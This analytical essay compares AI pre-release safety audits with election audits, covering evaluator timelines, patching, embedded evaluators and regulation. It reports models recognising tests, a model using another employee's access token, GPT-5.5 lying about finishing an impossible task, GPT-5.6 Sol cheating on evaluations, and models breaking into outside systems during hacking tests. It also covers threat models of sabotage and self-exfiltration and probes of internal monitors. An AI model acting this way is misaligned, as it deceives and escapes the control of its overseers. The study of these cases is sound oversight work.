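Someone also has to know that harm happened before it can be repaired, and it is easier to find out what an official did than what a model did. A school board's votes are in its minutes, so a new majority can go through them and decide which to reverse. A hosted model's conversations are private and spread across millions of users, and the developer may delete its records after a month. With open weights, there may be no records to check.

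The strongest point in favour of the hosted model is that its developer can stop it quickly. Nobody could have removed Machin and Moore from the North Little Rock school board within four hours of deciding that they had lost. But the two directors can't have cast very many votes in the month between taking their seats and dismissing Gardner, whereas a popular model answers millions of requests in a day. A developer can therefore still have more to repair, even after stopping a model sooner than a court could remove an official.

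An election dispute has a rightful winner, at least in principle, and the legal process is meant to put that person in office. A developer that withdraws a model only needs a replacement that is safe enough. A hosted release is therefore easier to reverse than an election, because an older model is often available, while overturning an election may require a new vote.

Elections have no close equivalent to the release of open weights. Even an official whom nobody manages to remove eventually reaches the end of a term, but a downloaded model doesn't expire. It may matter less as defences improve and better models appear, but if it can help someone make a weapon, it will still be able to do so in ten years.

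### Whether the earlier audit still applies

Patching a model after release changes part of what the evaluators tested, so some of their results may no longer apply. An election audit remains valid even if a court later removes the official, because the ballots stay the same.

In June, Anthropic reported a new filter for Fable 5 but did not mention retraining the model, so tests of what the underlying model could do without safeguards should still hold. The results from UK AISI and the bug bounties concerned the launch filters or closely related ones, so they are weaker evidence about the version that returned on July 1. Anthropic had acknowledged this general problem in its system card, where it called the results of Fable 5's ordinary safety tests a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates prompts and filters more often than it releases models.

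A stricter filter is the easiest change to assess. If it blocks everything the old one did and more, attacks that failed before should still fail. But retraining can make a filter miss things it used to catch, so testers should repeat the old attacks. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its jailbreak to the final version of the filters, which suggests that even modest changes can matter.

Loosening a filter is riskier. Anthropic stopped diverting most of the biology requests its filter had been catching to help people with ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. Many of the diversions had no safety benefit, but the earlier filter's success in blocking dangerous requests doesn't show that the looser one blocks them too.

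Further training invalidates more of an earlier audit than other changes do, because it can alter behaviour unintentionally. The GPT-4o update, for example, was supposed to make the model more helpful. After an update like that, evaluators would have to repeat most of their behavioural tests and probably some of their tests of dangerous abilities.

A new version of a model raises the same problem. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported. The findings on Mythos 5 are useful background on Mythos 5.1, but they can't show whether the changes introduced a fault.

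Requiring a complete new audit before every patch would be a mistake. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to leave the sycophantic model running while evaluators tested the earlier version it was restoring, even though that version had already been in use. But a developer that never repeats its audits could pass one in January and be selling a quite different model by June.

EU rules already address when developers must reassess a changed model. A release gate could require tests before or after a patch, depending on what the patch does. A developer might close accounts, tighten a filter or return to a previously audited version at once, and have evaluators repeat the affected tests within a fixed number of days. It would have to finish those tests before loosening a safeguard or deploying a retrained model. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have added its new hacking filter immediately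 in June, but its looser biology filter in August would have had to wait for tests.

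## How much testing is finished before models are released

Outside evaluators usually get a few days to three weeks with a frontier model before its release, judging by the periods that companies and evaluators have published. Some run out of time. In early 2026 one evaluator gave no verdict on a model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long, and the developer released the model anyway.

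### Published testing periods

The table shows how long one external evaluator had with each of nine models. Most of the figures come from the developers' own documents or their answers to surveys. The figures for GPT-4.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the exact dates for GPT-5, are less certain. They come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that quotes the original reports but that miclchen compiled with Claude and only spot-checked.

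| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time before release | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source | Unclear |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work | Probably early checkpoints and launch candidates |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release | An early snapshot |
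| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days of testing | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days of testing | An early snapshot |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days of testing | Two checkpoints slightly different from the released model |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AISI | About 2 days of testing | The launch version |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days of access | Unclear |

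The time an evaluator has access to a model can differ considerably from the time it spends working on it. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, four weeks before release. It worked for three weeks and shared preliminary results on August 1, which left OpenAI six days to respond before release. For Opus 4.5, CAISI had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red teaming. For o3, OpenAI counted 15 days and METR counted three weeks, perhaps because METR included time for analysis.

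Some developers report longer periods. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Google DeepMind said that one evaluator had continuous access to Gemini 2.5 Pro for three to five weeks before release. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. But neither company named its evaluators, so it is hard for outsiders to find out what the evaluators did in that time.

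The figures don't show a general decline in testing time. METR had a week with GPT-4.5 and ten business days with Mythos 5.1, although the longer period is still half of what is appropriate for most such tests under the EU's code of practice. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 and about two days for the launch version of Fable 5. The comparison is rough because these tests had different aims. With Opus 4.6 the institute looked for signs that the model would sabotage safety research, while with Fable 5 it tried to break the filters. SC Media reported that the institute called its Fable 5 findings "interim results from a compressed testing window".

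### Testing one version and releasing another

Evaluators often test an earlier version than the one the public gets. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI released a slightly different version on April 23. The two weeks after testing gave the company time to act on the findings, but also to change the model. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version.

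A small difference between the tested and released versions of a model may not matter much for a test of what the model knows. UK AISI, for example, tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. Such a difference matters more for a test of safeguards, because changing one setting can create or remove a vulnerability.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without UK AISI verifying that the final safeguards worked. The institute's experts had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute to check had a configuration problem that prevented verification.

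OpenAI did have other evidence from separate campaigns in which outside red teamers attacked the safeguards. The final configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that these campaigns had found and verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The objection is fair, because blocking known jailbreaks doesn't show that the people who broke the safeguards in six hours would fail to do it again. OpenAI could probably have finished this test in a matter of days by fixing the configuration and letting them try.

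### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI models for scheming, received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5, but Apollo would have needed much longer to finish its tests.

Apollo's preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no egregious misalignment. But the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary written with Anthropic, it warned that its testing should not count as evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

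Anthropic relied mostly on its own evidence instead. Its largest source was an automated audit, in which a version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual safeguards tested the new model in about 2,400 simulated situations and scored its behaviour. The new model did about as well as Opus 4.5 on most of the core safety measures.

Anthropic's staff had also used the model for their own work and sent in hundreds of observations, while an AI monitor checked about a tenth of its actions on coding tasks. The model was sometimes reckless. For example, when it lacked permission to submit some code, it found and used another employee's access token. Neither the staff nor the monitor found signs of systematic deception. Anthropic also reviewed training data, studied the model's internal workings, and analyzed conversations from an outside pilot.

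The main outside evidence on alignment came from three working days of testing by UK AISI. The institute saw no attempts to sabotage safety research, but cautioned that a model might attempt it very rarely, or wait until it was confident it would not be caught. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3 percent of UK AISI's interactions, compared with about 11 percent for two earlier models. Yet when the institute showed it a real conversation and a simulated one, it identified the simulation 80 percent of the time. Apollo had seen frequent remarks about testing, probably because its scenarios differed from UK AISI's in some way, but the evaluators had no time to find out how.

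Time pressure affected Anthropic's own tests too. Its engineers used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, but didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's evidence covered far more situations than Apollo could have tested in a few weeks, and the company published Apollo's statement in full. But Anthropic had hired Apollo so that someone else would look for hidden aims, and it ended up relying mainly on its own evidence for that question. The release may still have been justified, since Apollo reached no conclusion, which is different from finding a problem.

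Apollo did reach a conclusion about GPT-5.5 that April, even though the model showed clear signs of recognising an alignment test in 22.1 percent of samples. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the earlier models, although it lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4.

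Unlike election officials, Anthropic had no fixed deadline to meet on February 5. But Apollo's summary gives no estimate of how long the extra experiments would have taken, so promising to wait for them could have meant an indefinite delay. A rule requiring a verdict from every evaluator before release would also let any evaluator block a model by never finishing.

### GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. They found no public safety evaluation of Pro.

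They had noticed the gap during another project, when they spent $6,000 mistakenly running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking version. The scores were surprisingly high, and they found no published safety results to compare them with.

They later corrected the post. Pro appears to run the Thinking model several times on the same problem and choose the best result, so it is probably not a separate model. OpenAI had released Pro versions without their own system cards since at least o3-pro.

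OpenAI does not appear to have answered the claim about GPT-5.4 Pro directly, but the position it published seven weeks later on its next model suggests what it would say. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro because the underlying model is the same. It tests Pro separately when it judges that the extra computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

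This reasoning is sound up to a point, because customers can already run the ordinary model many times and pick the best answer, and its safety tests ought to allow for that. But Pro's extra computation can still improve results. On a test of designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 12.8 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 13.8 percent, and GPT-5.5 Pro 16.5 percent, so switching to Pro added more than moving to the new model did. If an ordinary model is just below a danger threshold, its Pro version may be above it. OpenAI tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology because the ordinary version was near the threshold.

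The post's title is therefore too strong. The post shows that OpenAI published no safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro itself, but accepts that OpenAI may have run tests internally. It also says the release was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's filters. Still, OpenAI applied the results for one system to a more capable one and published nothing to show why that was safe in this case.

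### Evaluators' working conditions

In July 2026, several evaluators described their difficulties in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some had only days to study a model instead of the weeks they once had. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its limit on requests, so they couldn't run large tests before release.

Good tests are also getting expensive. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

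Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed most of these problems to companies granting access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan said. An evaluator that complains about a short deadline may not get access to the next model. The testers who told Axios that deadlines were shrinking gave no figures for particular models, but their accounts are consistent with UK AISI's experience with Anthropic.

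An evaluator can do little when a company refuses it access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI but gave similar American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. People familiar with the decision said it caused concern in the British government, eWeek reported.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on companies for access and computing credits. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under OpenAI's usual confidentiality terms. METR (2026) says that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as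 "robust formal oversight".

METR didn't get a clear result from its main test either. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon, at a 50 percent success rate, to be 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

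METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. More days of access might not have helped, because the test had stopped working well.

Better information can partly make up for a short testing period. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). For Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This is efficient, but because most of the evidence comes from the developer, even a careful evaluator can miss what the developer leaves out or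 doesn't know.

### What the developers' own rules require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy on catastrophic risks. The policies tie safeguards to what a model can do, and people inside each company make the final decision.

Anthropic's specialist teams tested Opus 4.6 and wrote a report on its capabilities. A separate internal team reviewed and criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decided which level of safeguards the model needed. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating research, the policy would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

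Later in February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change. The index also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several leading companies in different countries stop together on terms others can verify.

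A developer that has promised to pause knows what to do when an unfinished audit leaves it unable to show that a model is safe. A promise to pause only if competitors do is much less useful for a decision about one model, because the competitors will rarely have stopped.

Anthropic now publishes a system card with each release and, less often, a risk report covering all its models. It says outside evaluators' findings contribute to its risk assessment and launch decisions, which is a weaker commitment than requiring those evaluators to finish before launch. It may also skip some expensive studies, including trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, if the model doesn't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

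When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic often assumes that it has. The company found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the safeguards for a model that could. This approach is sensible because the developer doesn't have to settle the question before release, but it works only if the stronger safeguards exist and someone has tested them.

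OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. The company treated GPT-5.5 as High in both biology and hacking and activated the corresponding safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and found that the hacking safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently, even though UK AISI had been unable to check the final version. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power.

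OpenAI has added one stricter rule for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use. This is close to a release gate, although it applies earlier and OpenAI runs the evaluation itself.

Google DeepMind's policy is the Frontier Safety Framework. Outside evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods and gave the company their analyses and raw data, but company staff rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside the company, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

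### Which tests could have changed a release

A test can change a release only if the developer gets the result in time and is willing to act on it. In the two clearest examples, developers acted on their own assessments. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after determining that its hacking abilities could reach the Critical level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

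| Test | Was it finished before release? | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview | Yes | Anthropic gave access only to selected partners |
| OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | Yes, and it led to more tests | OpenAI slowed the release |
| UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards | The attack was, but the check of the fix was not | OpenAI changed the safeguards but didn't wait for the check |
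| SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 | Yes, on earlier checkpoints | No known effect, though OpenAI had two weeks to act |
| METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 | Yes, as a preliminary assessment | It supported Anthropic's own conclusion |
| Apollo's tests of Opus 4.6 | No | None |

UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 had the most visible effect of the four outside tests, leading OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 could have produced a worrying result, but METR said it was not checking whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic would still have decided how to respond to such a result.

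Anthropic had prepared its report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 by the time the model launched, and planned to publish it shortly afterwards. The company's managers could use the report in deciding whether to release the model, but outside experts could criticise it only after the release.

When a model is released in stages, tests that are unfinished at the first stage can still affect the decision to widen access. OpenAI says it had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks when it released GPT-5.6 in a limited preview, and that it kept testing the model's safeguards during the preview. A serious finding during that testing could have delayed wider access, but it would have come too late to prevent anything the first users had already done.

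An outside test that changes nothing may still have been a real check, depending on what would have happened if the result had been bad. Kansas's November audits left every winner in place, as a good audit of an accurate count should. Hawaii's audit law specifies the response to a bad result before anyone votes. SecureBio and METR reported nothing alarming enough to show how OpenAI or Anthropic would have responded, and neither company had published a list of the outside findings that would stop a release.

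## Whether public release is the right moment to check

A newly elected official has no power until the term begins, so an audit finished before certification comes before any harm the wrong winner could do in office. An AI model may be in use long before its release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and had not released it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were already using its most capable models heavily, and that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems. If a model used this way is dangerous, a check that finishes just before release may come months too late.

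### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing a product before it goes on sale makes sense when the main danger is to the customer, as with cars and toys, but that a powerful AI model can also endanger the public while it is still inside the company. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

The risk that someone will steal a model's weights begins as soon as the model is worth stealing, and tests of its behaviour do little to prevent theft. METR considers training a model much harder to reverse than hosting it or using it internally. A company can end public access or tell its staff to stop using the model, but without strong security the weights remain a risk for as long as the company keeps them.

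Employees could also misuse the model, for ideological reasons or for practical gain. A test run after they have access can't prevent this.

Finally, the model might pursue aims its developer didn't intend. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR thought this could happen even during training.

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, went further in a July 2026 post on X quoted by Axios. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Hobbhahn wrote, arguing that a smart, misaligned model would already do harm during training or the company's own tests.

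That is a good reason to check such a model early, but it doesn't cover every danger. A model can do exactly what people ask and still be dangerous because it will explain to anyone how to make a pathogen. Most of the harm from that model would come after release, when the public can use it.

### When outside tests finish

For a 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether external evaluators had finished testing before or after "broad internal deployment", when many teams in the company can use the model for normal work. OpenAI said that external testing of GPT-5 had finished afterwards. xAI said that all outside tests of Grok 4 had finished before broad internal use. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said the same of its outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

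OpenAI gave the same answer in the 2026 edition, in a response discussing GPT-5.5. These are the companies' own accounts, and finishing tests early is weak evidence of their quality. That year, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade for overall safety and gave OpenAI a C.

OpenAI accepts that internal use can be risky. It told the institute that strong hacking skills could remove an obstacle for a model inclined to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research. It therefore has another AI model review what its internal coding agents do and how they reason, and alert staff to suspicious actions. The institute still advised OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use. OpenAI later required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before internal use, which follows that advice in part.

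Monitoring is a weak substitute for an early check if the monitors have gaps. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found vulnerabilities.

### Incidents during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reported that they did so autonomously during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

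Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The company found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

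These incidents support checking before release, but they also show that testing earlier isn't enough, because the harm happened during tests. Running test ballots through a scanner can't put anyone in office, whereas a hacking test can do real damage if the model can reach the internet, so someone has to check that the model is isolated before the test begins. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but doubted that people could reliably contain something much smarter than they are.

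### Periodic risk reports

One alternative is to audit a company on a regular schedule, regardless of what it is releasing. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition covered events up to July 15. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, could have asked for an external review but had not. METR reviewed two sections anyway.

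METR also studied the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's authorisation.

An assessment like this can cover models that the company may never release. It can also examine practices that depend on the company as much as the model, such as whether all internal use is monitored and how staff respond to alerts. An evaluator with access only to the model can't examine these practices.

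Periodic assessments can also make a hurried release test more useful. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 before its June release, it ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but they were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR also used trends from its Frontier Risk Report and a little extra information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

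The main weakness of a periodic review is delay. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, five weeks after the model's release. Its last review of the August risk report appeared on November 5, nearly four months after the date the report described and two months after Claude Fable 5.1 became public. Like Michigan's election audits, such reviews can improve what people do next time but come too late to affect the decision they examine.

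Periodic audits also take up evaluators' time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was prioritizing a longer assessment to be repeated regularly. Until there are more evaluators, extra periodic audits may mean fewer tests before release.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators can also shorten the delay by working inside the company for months. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

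Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun doing this with METR. It gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions.

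Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto what METR publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic didn't block it or redact anything.

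OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The programme appears much more restrictive than Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

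The published terms differ considerably.

| Assessment | Staff and time | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people for 4 months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
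| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Apollo also can't report what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless it establishes the finding independently or gets a formal attestation from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses the attestation, Apollo can say so. METR plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success.

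The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction here, because a check before release is most likely to miss those models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will have access to at least one such model. If they found that it deceived its testers, they could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The committee could then press OpenAI to act, but the public would not learn of the finding from Transluce.

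None of the terms Transluce lists would let it delay a release or stop internal use. Gyges objected more broadly to METR's role at Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of secure authority seems the bigger problem, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. But Gyges's claim that METR isn't a meaningful check looks too strong given what METR published in November.

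### METR's finding about the August report

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible.

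METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". On this evidence, the public report was accurate about the central estimate but understated how close Anthropic might be to doubling its speed.

The difference matters because Anthropic treats a certain level of acceleration as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

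Using internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff, METR also made its own estimate that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

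An ordinary test before release could not have produced these findings. Evaluators using an outside connection can measure a model's programming skill, but they can't see how much faster the company's research is going or compare a private report with the public one.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement. Kansas's county commissioners, by contrast, canvass election results in public while keeping individual votes secret.

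### Why release needs its own check

METR supported testing before public deployment, calling it "likely a necessary measure", but also argued for earlier checks. It wanted more attention to earlier risks because companies had neglected them.

Release greatly increases the number of people who use a model. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million requests. If 5,000 employees each send it 200 requests a day before release, it will give about one such answer a day. That rises to about 1,000 a day if 100 million people each send it ten requests a day after release.

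Public release also changes who uses the model. A company chooses its employees and can watch how they use the model, while the public includes determined attackers. Release also lets outsiders try to copy the model's abilities, and if the weights are open, they can copy the model itself.

Internal use has its own dangers, even with fewer users. Some staff use versions with fewer safeguards, and internal agents may have access to the company's code and model weights. A single internal failure could do more damage than thousands of bad answers to the public. The check before internal use matters most for a model that might sabotage research, while the check before release probably matters most for one that might help strangers make weapons.

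Early checks also can't replace later ones because the model keeps changing. Evaluators who test it before internal use may get a version that hasn't finished training and doesn't have the filters meant for public use. They could still find that it is dangerous, but they can't tell whether the safeguards on the released version will work.

### A sequence of checks

A developer could instead require a check before each large increase in access. The table gives one possible sequence.

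| Step | Main new danger | What has to be finished first |
|---|---|---|
| Broad internal use | Theft, misuse by staff, or sabotage by the model | Security of the weights, tests for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and a test of the monitors |
| Limited outside access | Misuse by a customer, or by someone who steals a customer's account | Attacks on the safeguards, and a written list of findings that would stop wider access |
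| General release | Determined attackers and very large numbers of users | External tests of the final version and its safeguards, including any fixes |

Testing a model requires using it, so the first step can't come before all internal use. A small team could work with the model under close supervision while the tests run, which is consistent with METR's advice to test at least before widespread internal use. After the incidents of summer 2026, the team should confirm that the test environment is isolated before giving the model tools.

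The developer wouldn't need to repeat every check at each step, because some results stay valid unless it trains the model further. Evaluators who already work inside the company could reuse earlier results more easily than a new team that has to learn its systems. Periodic reports would still be useful for models that stay at the first step, such as the unreleased one that Anthropic disclosed in August.

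A developer whose model fails the check before public release can keep using it internally if the model passed the earlier check for internal use. If the model fails that earlier check, the developer still has its weights, which somebody could steal, so it has to secure or delete them.

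## Who can require an audit or stop a release

Most safety audits so far have happened because a developer chose to allow them. The European Union and three US states have passed laws on the subject. The US government had no such law when it delayed the release of models from two companies in June 2026.

A law can require a developer to test a model, finish the tests before release, publish a report, or obtain a favourable finding. A developer that only has to publish a report could announce that its model helps people make weapons and release it the same day. If the law requires a favourable finding, the developer can't do that, but much then depends on who makes the finding.

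### The EU Code of Practice

The EU comes closest to a release gate. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Developers can meet these duties by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, dates from July 2025, and its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Meta declined to sign that month, so it must show its compliance with the Act in another way.

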